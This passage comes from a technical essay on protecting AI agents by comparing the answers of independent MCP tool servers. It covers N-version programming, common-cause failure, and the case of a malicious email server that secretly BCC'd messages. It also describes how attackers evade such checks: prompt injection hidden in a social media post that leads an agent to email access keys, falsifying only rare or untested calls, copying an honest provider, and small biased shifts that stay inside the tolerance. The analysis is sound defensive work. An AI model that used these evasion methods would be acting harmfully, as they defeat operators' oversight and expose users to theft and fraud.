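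Running both servers on the user's own machine removes the outside host, but the servers then share that machine. The Model Context Protocol policy notes that a local server may have the same privileges as the client that starts it. A compromised server with those privileges could alter the other server's files and make the two answers match. Running each server in its own restricted environment reduces this risk.

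Even two remote providers share the user's network connection. Encryption normally prevents anyone on the network from changing their answers. But some companies route traffic through a proxy that decrypts it for inspection, and an attacker who controls the proxy could alter both answers.

### Upstream source

Most tools depend on someone else's service. Tools that retrieve data or interact with web services made up 76.6% of the MCP tools in Kim and colleagues' data. Two such tools may return the same false answer because they got it from the same source, even if they differ in every other layer.

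Read calls are easier to compare than send calls, because sending an email through two of the 18 Gmail tools would send it twice. When an agent asks two Gmail wrappers for yesterday's messages, both read the same mailbox, so their lists should match once the comparator has converted them to canonical form. If one wrapper hides a security warning or changes the bank details on an invoice, the comparator can detect it. But if an attacker has broken into the Google account and deleted the warning, the comparator can't detect the deletion, because both wrappers will return the same incomplete list.

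| Situation | Two wrappers over one source | Two separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| One wrapper returns false data | Comparison can expose it | Comparison can expose it |
| An upstream source returns false data | Comparison cannot expose it | Comparison can expose it if the other source is right |
| Both providers are honest | Few differences, mostly from the wrappers' own faults and limits | More differences in timing, coverage and definitions |

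Comparing results from separate sources also requires a wider tolerance, which lets a compromised wrapper change a value further without being flagged. Two wrappers over one exchange-rate feed should return exactly the same rate for the same moment, so the comparator can flag any difference. With three providers, an operator can require an exact match between two wrappers over one source and check their rate against a second source with a wider tolerance.

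Whether to compare two wrappers around the same source or two separate sources depends on where an attack is likely. A wrapper that one volunteer maintains is probably easier to compromise than Gmail itself, so comparing wrappers covers much of the risk. With prices from a small data supplier, the source may be the weaker part. Some data, such as a private mailbox, has only one source, so only the wrappers can be compared.

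In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a check works when it relies on the same corrupted evidence as the answer, using a language model's answers rather than tool servers. For each of 60 questions about company filings, they multiplied the correct figure in a passage by 0.73, 0.82, 1.18 or 1.27. Mistral-7B, a small model, answered each question five times from the original passage and five times from the altered one.

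Accuracy fell from 50% with the original passages to zero with the altered ones, while average agreement among the five answers rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.59. An operator who used agreement as a sign of accuracy would have missed this drop.

The team then tried two checks on the answers to the altered passages, both of which looked for the answer's figure in a passage. Checking the passage the model had read flagged 35% of the answers, while checking the original passage flagged 77%. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1-8B, which reasons before it answers. On 40 questions, the first check flagged 68% of its answers and the second flagged 90%.

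All of Mistral's answers were wrong in this test, so a perfect check would have flagged every one. The first check caught only answers with a number that was not in the passage, so it could never flag the altered figure, which was. The second check missed answers in which the model had chosen the wrong number from the original passage.

The 77% is an upper bound for this kind of check because the second check always had an uncorrupted original to consult, whereas a real second source may be wrong, late or missing. A comparator does have the advantage of comparing a named field with the same field from another provider. A figure that is wrong by 18% or more would exceed any sensible tolerance, regardless of the other numbers in the passage.

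The same system also failed without deliberate corruption. When asked about Nvidia's revenue, it answered with figures from a sample file about AMD, another chip maker. Its validator accepted the answer because the numbers matched notes computed from that file. Checking Nvidia's filing separately would have revealed the mistake.

It can be difficult to find out whether two providers share a source, because they don't always name their suppliers. Documentation, contracts and copyright notices may help. Otherwise, the buyer can look for errors the providers share. Two correct closing prices should match even if they come from separate sources, but the same wrong price on the same day suggests a common supplier. Identical coverage gaps and update times are weaker clues.

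### How many alternatives exist

MCPacific suggests that second providers are plentiful. It covers 1.33 million tools on 124,267 servers with public code, collected from 17 marketplaces. It sorts 953,172 of these tools into 58,915 capabilities, such as sending an email through Gmail. Of the sorted tools, 98.5% have at least one other tool in the same capability, and 74.1% have at least 20.

Yet 24.8% of the capabilities contain only one tool. The two figures are consistent because these capabilities contain about 14,600 tools, or 1.5% of the total. An operator will usually find several candidates for a common function but may find none for an unusual one.

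The 98.5% overstates how many of these tools have an independent alternative. MCPacific counts any other tool in the same capability, even one from the same repository, and does not check whether two tools share a host or an upstream source. The sorting is also imperfect. In a check of 200 tools, each paired with another from its capability, 85% of the pairs did the same job. The percentage excludes about 375,000 tools that MCPacific could not sort, many because they lacked a usable description. MCPacific may also miss some alternatives because it doesn't cover closed-source or remote-only servers.

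Some listed alternatives won't work. In Afsar's sample of 400 servers, 48.8% started and another 13.3% needed credentials that the test did not supply. If all of the second group would have worked with credentials, the total would be 62%. Two servers chosen at random would both work between 24% and 38% of the time, depending on how many of the second group work. Afsar tried each server only once, so some failures may have been temporary.

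### An audit of three providers

Suppose a company wants its agent to look up closing exchange rates. It considers three fictional providers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and plans to accept a rate when any two of them return it. The company collects evidence on each layer.

| Layer | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and account | Large company | Freelance developer | Small company | None found |
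| Source code | Its own, public | Edited copy of Alder's | Its own, closed | Alder and Birch |
| Libraries and kit | TypeScript kit, weekly updates | TypeScript kit, frozen | Python kit | Alder and Birch, in part |
| Host | Large cloud company | Its own machine | Same cloud company as Alder | Alder and Cedar |
| Upstream source | Central bank | Commercial data supplier | Undisclosed | Probably Birch and Cedar |

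Company records and publishing accounts show three separate owners. A buyer who stopped there would conclude that the providers were independent.

The tool descriptions look different, but a similarity tool gives Alder's and Birch's code a high score. The buyer reads both and finds that Birch copied the code that requests and parses the rates. An exploit against that code would probably work on both servers. Cedar says it wrote its own server but does not share its code, so the buyer records this as an unverified claim.

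Birch's lock file lists many of the same packages as Alder's, but in versions four months older, so a short-lived hijacked release would probably affect Alder but not Birch. Cedar's component list is based on the Python kit, so it shares fewer packages with the other two. A flaw in the protocol itself could still affect all three.

According to address records, Alder and Cedar are hosted by the same cloud company. Their accounts are separate, so a password stolen from Alder would not give access to Cedar's machines. However, an attacker with broad access to the cloud company's own systems could alter both providers' machines. The token from Smithery would have allowed the same kind of attack on a smaller scale.

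Cedar refuses to name its supplier. The buyer compares 90 days of past rates from Birch and Cedar and finds that they match to the last digit, even on a day when both were wrong. The buyer treats the two as sharing a source unless Cedar can show otherwise.

The protocol is the only layer all three providers share, but every pair shares at least one other. With a quorum of two, three providers are therefore no safer than one against an attacker who exploits the code Alder and Birch share, breaks into the cloud company or corrupts the data supplier, because any one of these attacks could get a false rate accepted.

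The common supplier also distorts the vote when nobody is attacking. Alder reports a central bank's afternoon rate, while Birch and Cedar report the rate at the market's close. Birch and Cedar will nearly always match, and they will often outvote Alder. An operator who drops the provider that is outvoted most often would remove the only one with its own source.

Requiring all three providers to match would force an attacker to corrupt more than one of the shared layers. However, if each provider independently answers 90% of requests, the comparator would receive all three replies only 73% of the time, but at least two 97% of the time. Even when all three replied, Alder's different rate would often prevent a match.

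Replacing one provider is a better solution. The buyer finds a fourth company, Dogwood, which has its own code and host and uses a third data source. That source also reports the rate at the market's close. If Dogwood replaces Cedar, the providers no longer have a host or supplier in common, and only the code that Alder and Birch share remains. The buyer can inspect that code, but it could not inspect the cloud company's systems or the supplier's data. It also asks Alder for a closing rate, so that all three providers answer the same question.

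One exploit could still make Alder and Birch return the same false rate. To prevent that shared error from deciding the vote, the comparator can count them as one voter and release a rate only if Dogwood matches at least one of them. If each provider answers 90% of requests, this rule would produce a result about 89% of the time.

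## How often separately built systems fail together

Dogwood, the provider that replaces Cedar in the audit above, has its own code, host and data source. It could still return the same wrong answer as another provider, because programmers who have never met can make the same mistake. Engineers have studied this risk since the 1970s through a method called N-version programming.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same input, and a voter passes on the majority answer, so a fault in one version does no harm if the others outvote it. Some systems use only two versions and stop when they disagree. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected after a short delay if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals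 red when its two programs disagreed. A comparator that withholds a price when two providers disagree works the same way.

The case for the method is that independent failures rarely coincide. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions both fail on only one input in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar points, checked them against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference book but not discuss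 the project with each other.

Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each run produced 241 values, and one wrong value made the run a failure.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

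Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when numbers are rounded. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can form a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed because of it, so did the first. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

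Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One objection was that students are not professional developers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a reason to think the task itself was close to a worst case. The program combined many conditions with a logical "or", which hides an error in one condition whenever another condition is true. The same inputs therefore tend to expose errors in several versions, even if the errors are unrelated.

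Later experiments had better results, though shared faults still limited the gains. Bishop reports that a voting group of three versions failed about four times less often than a single version in a NASA experiment, and about 13 times less often in a flight-control experiment with stricter procedures and more testing.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separate teams can produce programs that fail together. Its model considers every program that competent teams might write from a specification. For an input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that get it wrong. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is *p*, the failure rate of a typical program.

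Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

chance that both fail = average of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on the same input would be *p*², where *p* is the average chance that one program fails. The actual chance is *p*² plus the variance in that failure chance across inputs. So unless every input is equally hard, programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

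For example, suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 1% of programs fail on each of them, while the other 10% are hard and 11% of programs fail on each. The average failure rate is 2%. Two programs both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.11² = 0.13% of inputs, more than three times the 0.04% expected if failures were independent.

In Littlewood and Miller's extension of this model, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), the teams may use deliberately different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* gives the example of a design authority that requires different languages and testing techniques. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that such a pair could in theory do better than independence. In the example, this happens if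 each method has its own hard 10%:

| Which inputs are hard | Failure rate of each program | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs are equally hard | 2% | 0.04% |
| The same 10% are hard for both programs | 2% | 0.13% |
| A different 10% are hard for each program | 2% | 0.03% |

Bishop describes programs that teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote for a nuclear reactor's protection system. Researchers later switched individual faults on and off to see which ones caused failures together. In one pair, the first fault could only make its program wrongly return 1 and the second could only make its program wrongly return 0, so the two programs were never both wrong. Other pairs of faults coincided far more often than chance would predict, mostly because of problems in the requirements. Using different methods therefore helps only if it changes which inputs are hard to handle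 correctly.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five crashed at once and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 admission tests. The remaining 48 programs ran on a million random inputs.

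More than half of the programs (27) never failed, but the others often failed together. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages did little to prevent this. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

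The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes cover them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, while a circle just wide enough for the two outer points also covers the middle one.

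Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible voting groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Failures were almost all-or-nothing, which the averages don't show. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, and so did the groups at the 95th and 99th percentiles. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of groups would then include at least two of those 18 programs and so get all 419 inputs wrong. Almost none of the other groups failed on any input.

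Much of the improvement also came from outvoting one very bad program. It failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of the average for single programs. Without it, that average would be about 173, and voting would reduce it only to about 123. This protection against one bad program is valuable, and is what a comparator has to provide when a single server is compromised, but the vote could not correct a mistake shared by most of the programs voting.

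### How much of the expected gain voting delivers

The missile program is a single task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured the effect of shared failures across 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models attempted each problem several times, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The team discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest.

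They then divided the actual gain from voting by the gain voting would have produced if failures were independent. For example, if voting raised the success rate by four percentage points but would have raised it by ten with independent failures, the score would be 0.4.

A single solution was fully correct 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three solutions and 91% with five, for scores of 0.43 and 0.44. The scores depended mostly on whether the solutions came from different models:

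| Solutions in the vote | Three solutions | Five solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The best single model, GPT-OSS, was right 98% of the time after the basic tests. No combination of models beat it, and the best pair reached 97%. Failures that looked different often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same error in reasoning about the layout of a grid.

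Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models. Newer models should make fewer mistakes on problems like these, but the mistakes they still make may or may not overlap less. In this study, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Two providers that used the same model to write their servers may therefore share faults even if neither copied the other's code.

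These scores measure whether a vote returns the right answer. A pair of providers has an easier task, because it only has to detect that something is wrong. Bishop calculates that if each version has a 90% chance of being fault-free, at least two of three voting versions will be fault-free 97% of the time. A pair that stops at any disagreement is safe 99% of the time, because it is at risk only if both versions are faulty.

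In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) used AI to build five versions of a drawing program and found most of the gaps in the specification when he compared the second version with the first. In two versions, for instance, reducing a green colour's saturation to zero and raising it again turned it red, while two others restored the green. All five versions were built from the same specification, so comparing them could expose places where it was unclear but not a rule that was clear and wrong.

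### The common-cause formula

Engineers often describe shared failures with a single number, β (beta). For tool servers, β is the share of compromises that have a common cause, meaning one event or weakness that lets an attacker take over several providers together. If each provider has a probability *p* of being compromised during some period, then for two providers:

chance that both are compromised = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

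The first term is the chance of a common cause. The second is the chance that two separate attacks succeed. (The formula ignores the very small overlap between them.)

With *p* = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the probability that both providers are compromised is 0.002 + 0.018² ≈ 0.0023, or 0.23%. If compromises were independent, it would be 0.02² = 0.0004, or 0.04%. Both providers are therefore almost six times as likely to be compromised when a tenth of compromises have a common cause.

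Adding more providers of the same kind hardly reduces this risk. Suppose the comparator accepts an answer only if every provider returns it, so that an attacker has to control them all:

| Number of providers | All compromised, if independent | All compromised, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.2006% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 0.2000% |

Adding providers cannot reduce the risk below β*p*, here 0.2%, because a common cause affects all of them. If the comparator has three providers but accepts any two matching answers, the risk rises to about 0.30%.

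The operator can lower this floor by choosing providers with less in common. With two providers and β = 0.01, the risk falls to 0.06%. With β = 0.5, it is about 1%, still half the risk of using one provider. Adding a third provider that the common cause does not affect also lowers the risk, to about 0.005% if all three have to match and β is 0.1 for the original pair.

Nobody has measured β for tool servers, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The programming experiments offer a rough comparison. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, an average program failed on about 702 inputs per million and an average pair failed together on about 13, which gives a β of about 0.02. The totals from Ron and colleagues imply about 387 failures per program and 57 joint failures per pair, which gives a β of about 0.15. Both estimates are based on programming mistakes on random inputs, so they may not apply to attacks,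 which are not random.

### From accidents to attacks

A faulty program fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that these failures look random only because nobody knows which input will come next. An attacker who can choose the input removes that uncertainty.

In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the shared failures affected about one random input in 2,400. But an attacker who knew about the circle mistake could construct such an input every time and make about 31% of the voting groups accept a wrong answer without compromising any server. Unusual inputs are a natural place to look for such mistakes. When Nogueira and colleagues tested inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, the programs' failures coincided even more than on ordinary inputs.

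Attackers can also look for what the providers share, such as the code that Birch copied from Alder. If an attacker targets both providers, β could be close to 1, and the second provider would add almost no protection. An attacker who hijacks one server without knowing that its users have a second is much less likely to control both. So the same two providers can have a low β against one attacker and a high β against another.

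Operators cannot determine by testing how often separately built systems will fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. They were writing about accidental failures. Records of past attacks are an even weaker guide, because attackers can change their methods once they learn how a defence works.

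The formula overestimates the risk in one respect, because it counts every case in which both servers are compromised. To get past the comparator, they must also return matching false answers to the same request. Eckhardt and Lee distinguish between identical and different wrong outputs but count both as system failures, because they assume that a critical system cannot stop safely. An agent that looks up an exchange rate usually can, so two different false rates only cause an alarm.

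If *m* is the chance that the false answers match after a common-cause attack and *r* is the chance that they match after two unrelated attacks, then:

chance of an undetected false answer = *m*β*p* + *r*((1 − β)*p*)²

This is an upper limit, because a compromised server may return false answers to only some requests. One attacker who controls both servers can make them return the same rate, so *m* may be close to 1. Two unrelated attackers are unlikely to choose rates within 0.1% of each other. With *m* = 1 and *r* = 0.01, requiring a match lowers the risk for the original pair from 0.232% to 0.2003%, because it removes almost all the risk from separate attacks but none of the risk from a common cause.

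Some common causes do not give an attacker this much control. A hijacked package that returns a random number from each server would compromise both providers, but their answers would rarely match. In that case *m* is small and the comparator is still useful.

Whether false answers match also depends on the kind of answer requested. If an agent asks two compromised servers whether a software package is safe and the true answer is no, both attackers have to say yes, so their answers match even if they haven't coordinated. The answers also match if both servers hide a result by reporting that they found nothing. For these requests *r* is close to 1, so requiring the false answers to match gives the comparator little or no extra protection.

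## What comparison cannot see, and calls that must not be repeated

Comparing answers cannot expose a server that returns exactly what the user asked for and steals the data it handled along the way.

### The email server that did its job

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, was copying every message to its publisher. The publisher had taken the code of Postmark's genuine server from GitHub and released it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the publisher's address in the BCC field, where other recipients could not see it. Postmark stated that it had never published its own MCP server on npm and that its email service was unaffected.

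Each message reached its intended recipient, and the agent received an accurate report of success. If an operator had compared that report with one from an honest email server, the two would have matched.

Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess that assumes a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads and says the developer uploaded the package on September 15. If that date is right, the developer built a clean record of 15 harmless versions in only about two weeks. Many users then received the bad version automatically because, as *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes, running the latest release is common practice.

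### Limits on what a server can reach

The usual protection against theft is to restrict the server itself. *AgentBound* (2025) describes a system that starts each local server in a container with no privileges, then grants only the folders, settings and network addresses the server has declared and the user has approved. In one test, a server written to steal an SSH key, a file that gives access to other machines, succeeded when run without the container. With the network blocked, the server read the key but could not send it. Under the full restrictions, it could not read the key.

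This would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the stolen copies left through Postmark's own service, which the package had to reach to send email. Blocking all network access is rarely possible, since 83.1% of the 296 popular servers that *AgentBound* analysed needed outgoing access.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap using malicious versions of a note-reading tool, written by a language model. With no restrictions, 91 of them leaked data. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent the data to the attacker's own host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted address. The researchers chose that mix, so the numbers don't show how often real attackers use permitted addresses.

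Catching the other 20 requires control over what the server sends or what it knows. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test environment that records the requests MCP servers make to outside services. A similar log would have shown a BCC address that the agent had never supplied. Comparing what the agent asked for with what the server did requires no second provider, but the operator must be able to read the server's traffic, and an attacker can disguise stolen text by encoding it.

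Aun and colleagues limit the data the server holds. One of their malicious tools, which reads text from scanned documents, keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and attaches it to the next invoice it sends to a permitted text-recognition service. Their defence runs every call in a fresh copy of the tool that holds only the data its destination is allowed to receive, then discards the copy. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs with this defence, while the other setups leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. The method does not cover harmful commands to a permitted destination, which seem to include adding a BCC address.

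None of this works on a remote server, because the operator cannot put it in a container or copy it. The operator can only limit what the server receives. A weather server, for instance, needs a city but not the calendar entry that mentions it. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), MCP has no field where a server declares the sensitivity of the data it may handle, and no check of this by the host. The limits therefore have to come from the credentials. Help Net Security reports Noma Security's advice to use credentials that belong to one user, cover one task and expire. For example, an email server whose credentials only let it write drafts cannot send a copy of a message to anyone.

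Data can also leak when every server is honest. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who hides instructions in a social media post. The agent reads the post, opens a local file of access keys and emails it to the attacker, and each tool does what the agent requested. As with ForcedLeak, comparing two servers that read the same post would not reveal the attack. The team found that 370 of 1,360 servers had tools that could be used in such an attack.

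### False answers on chosen requests

An attacker who falsifies answers is safest doing so rarely. A compromised price server might, for example, be accurate for every order below €100,000. If the comparator checks every call against an honest provider, even one false answer causes a mismatch. But an operator who checks only some calls, tests a server once before approving it or relies on its past record can miss the false answer.

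Aun and colleagues tried two pre-approval tests on 52 releases with hidden malicious code. The first made three calls with bait data and flagged 28 releases. It missed some that waited before acting and some that reacted only to a marker in a document. The second scanned the code and flagged only one release after the team had disguised the malicious parts. The releases stole data but did not falsify answers, and three calls is a short test.

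An operator who can't compare every call should make the checks unpredictable. If the rule is to check every payment above €1,000, an attacker can keep to €999. Selecting calls at random prevents this, and the operator can still give valuable calls a higher chance of selection. The checks must also look like ordinary calls. If identical test questions arrive from the same account at 2 a.m. every night, a compromised server could recognise them and answer them correctly.

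Random checks will eventually expose a server that often returns false answers, and will do so sooner if they cover a larger share of calls. They will probably miss a server that returns a false answer only once. If a single false answer could cause a serious loss, the operator has to compare providers' answers on every call of that kind before the agent acts on the result.

### Copying an honest provider

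A compromised server also needs correct answers for the requests the attacker wants to leave alone. The easiest way to get them is to forward each request to an honest competitor and repeat the reply. The two servers' answers then match, although only one server has looked anything up. In a group of three, any mistake by the copied provider gets two votes. The attacker also learns the honest answer before replying, which makes it easy to return a false one just inside the tolerance.

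Engineers can prevent one form of copying by making each provider commit to its answer before it sees anyone else's:

1. Each provider joins its name, the request, its answer and a long random number, and sends only the hash.
2. When the comparator has every hash, it asks for the answers and the random numbers.
3. It recalculates each hash and rejects any answer that does not match.

A provider cannot change its answer after the first step without changing the hash. The random number is needed because an exchange rate has only a few thousand plausible values, and a copier could otherwise hash them all to find the match. Without the provider's name, a copier could repeat the honest provider's hash and later its answer.

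This works when providers can learn each other's answers only from the exchange itself, for example because they post them to a shared log. It adds little in the usual arrangement, where each reply reaches the client over its own encrypted connection, because the copier can send its own request to the honest provider, as any customer could, and commit to the result. A short deadline makes copying harder, though the extra request may take only a fraction of a second. Copying is blocked only if the honest provider requires a credential that the copier lacks, as with a private account. Otherwise the best evidence is mistakes that two providers share, which is the kind of evidence that exposed Cedar's supplier in the earlier audit.

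### Small errors in one direction

An attacker can also keep false answers within the tolerance. Suppose the difference between two honest providers' rates has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03%. The attacker takes over one provider and shifts its rate by 0.02%, always against the customer. With a tolerance of 0.1%, more than 99% of these answers still pass. On €1 million, the shift costs the customer about $217.

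A single comparison cannot reveal the shift, because it is smaller than the normal scatter. Over many comparisons, however, the honest differences cancel out and the shift does not. If *b* is the average difference, *s* the normal standard deviation and *n* the number of comparisons, the operator can calculate:

*z* = *b*√*n* / *s*

After 36 comparisons, the shift gives *z* = 0.02 × 6 / 0.03 = 4. Chance alone would produce a value this far from zero about once in 16,000 times. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the precision required, so a shift of 0.005% takes 576 comparisons to reach the same *z*.

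An attacker who knows whether the customer is buying or selling euros can raise the rate for buyers and lower it for sellers, which leaves the average difference between providers close to zero. The operator should therefore record whether each difference helped or hurt the customer, and avoid telling the server which side of the trade the customer is on. Comparisons made in the same minute tend to share an error, so the operator should not count them as separate evidence.

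Honest providers can also consistently differ in one direction, as Alder did. The operator can measure that normal gap and look for changes in it. Like setting a threshold, this works only if the providers are honest at the start.

### Omissions that look like poor coverage

Missing items are harder to judge than wrong ones because uncompromised tools also leave out many items, and a compromised server can hide a deliberate omission among these ordinary gaps.

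If one monitoring server lists alert 4471 and the other does not, the comparator can first request that alert by number from the second server. The server will usually return it if the alert was missing only because of ranking or a limit on the length of the list. If the server reports that it does not have a record it returned last week, somebody should find out why.

Patterns across many omissions can also be informative. Suppose a supplier-search server has left out six offers, all from one company that accounts for a tenth of the offers on the market. If omissions were random, the chance that all six would come from a company named in advance would be one in a million. But an honest server's omissions are not random, and this server may have no access to that company's catalogue. An operator who asks each provider at the start what it covers can at least tell a declared gap from a new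 one.

Tracking changes in a server's output won't reveal a category that the server has left out since its first day. For some tasks, the comparator can accept any item that either server reports. This is often worthwhile for security alerts, because a compromised server can then add false alerts but can't hide real ones, and a false alert usually wastes only the time spent looking at it.

### Why a write call cannot be sent twice

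All these checks assume that making the same call twice is harmless. That is true of read calls but often not of write calls, which change something.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier €2,000, and the comparator sends the request to two payment servers. Both are honest, so both pay, and the supplier receives €4,000. Each server also returns its own transaction number. If the comparator treats these numbers as part of the answer, it will find a mismatch and query both servers again, as it does for read calls. Both will pay again, bringing the supplier's total to €8,000 without any attack having taken place.

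Repeating an idempotent write call changes nothing further. For example, setting a customer's status to "active" twice has the same result as setting it once. Payments, orders and emails are not idempotent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes rules for telling safe sequences of calls from unsafe ones. The user must confirm any destructive call beforehand, and the agent must never repeat a write that is not idempotent and must read the current state before changing it. Software can check a record of the agent's calls against these rules if every tool has a declaration of what it changes. The operator should write those declarations, since a compromised server could describe a payment as a harmless lookup.

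Duplicates can occur with a single server too. Zheng, Long and colleagues point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) that a reply can time out after the write has taken effect. If the write was a payment, the agent sees a failure, tries again and pays twice. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to the request. A service that receives the same key again should not repeat the action.

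An idempotency key does not make it safe to send the same payment to two providers. If both are wrappers around the same bank, the key prevents a double payment only if each provider passes it on unchanged, and a compromised one may not. Two separate payment companies share no record of keys, so the key cannot stop both from making the payment.

### Compare the action, then read it back

The comparator can still protect a write call by comparing the information around it and letting only one server carry it out. For the payment, the procedure would be:

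1. Hold the payment that the agent proposes.
2. Ask two providers for the invoice amount, the supplier's account number and whether anyone has already paid.
3. If the answers match each other and the proposed payment, send it once, through one server, with an idempotency key.
4. Ask a different provider to read the account's recent transactions, and look for exactly one payment of €2,000 to the right account.
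5. If the record differs, stop further payments and alert a person.

The comparison in step 2 prevents a compromised data server from supplying the attacker's account number. The read-back in step 4 catches a payment server that sends the money elsewhere or pays twice. The read-back has to go through another provider, because a compromised server can also misreport its own work. The two providers should read the same bank account, so here the operator wants two wrappers over one source.

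Read-back would also have worked on postmark-mcp. Koi and Postmark both told affected users to check their email logs, and Koi told them to look for the extra address. A second tool that read the log after each email could have found that address after the first email, although the attacker would already have received that message.

The main weakness of read-back is that it detects a harmful write only after it has happened. A spending limit on the payment server's credential caps the loss. If the service supports drafts, one server can prepare the payment or email, another can read the draft, and a person or a separate program can release it. The check then happens before the payment or email is sent, provided that the server writing the draft has no permission to release it.

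Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that delays actions in a similar way. It keeps changes to files in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. The team tested it on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden action, such as sending a summary of a log that contained a secret key. Without protection, all 45 actions went through. Adapters that the team modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45.

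Those tests did not involve false tool results. Cordon traces how one result leads to the next but has no second source to check any of them against, so if a trusted invoice server returned an attacker's account number, it could pass Cordon's checks. An outbox would still be a natural place to run the comparator.

The situation can also change between the check and the action. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and prepares to put it into use. Before it does, someone may add a harmless audit note, or the snapshot may fail a new validation. Both events raise the snapshot's version number, so a rule that stops the agent whenever the version has changed would stop it even if someone had only added a note. Checking again whether the snapshot is valid would stop the agent only if validation had failed. Similarly, the comparator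 should check again that an invoice is still unpaid just before sending a payment. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a colleague could pay the same invoice a second later.

### A trial of checking before retrying

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a simple form of read-back in August 2026. An agent running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite had two tasks in a simulated business system. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message, and the other was to enter an invoice and mark it as recorded.

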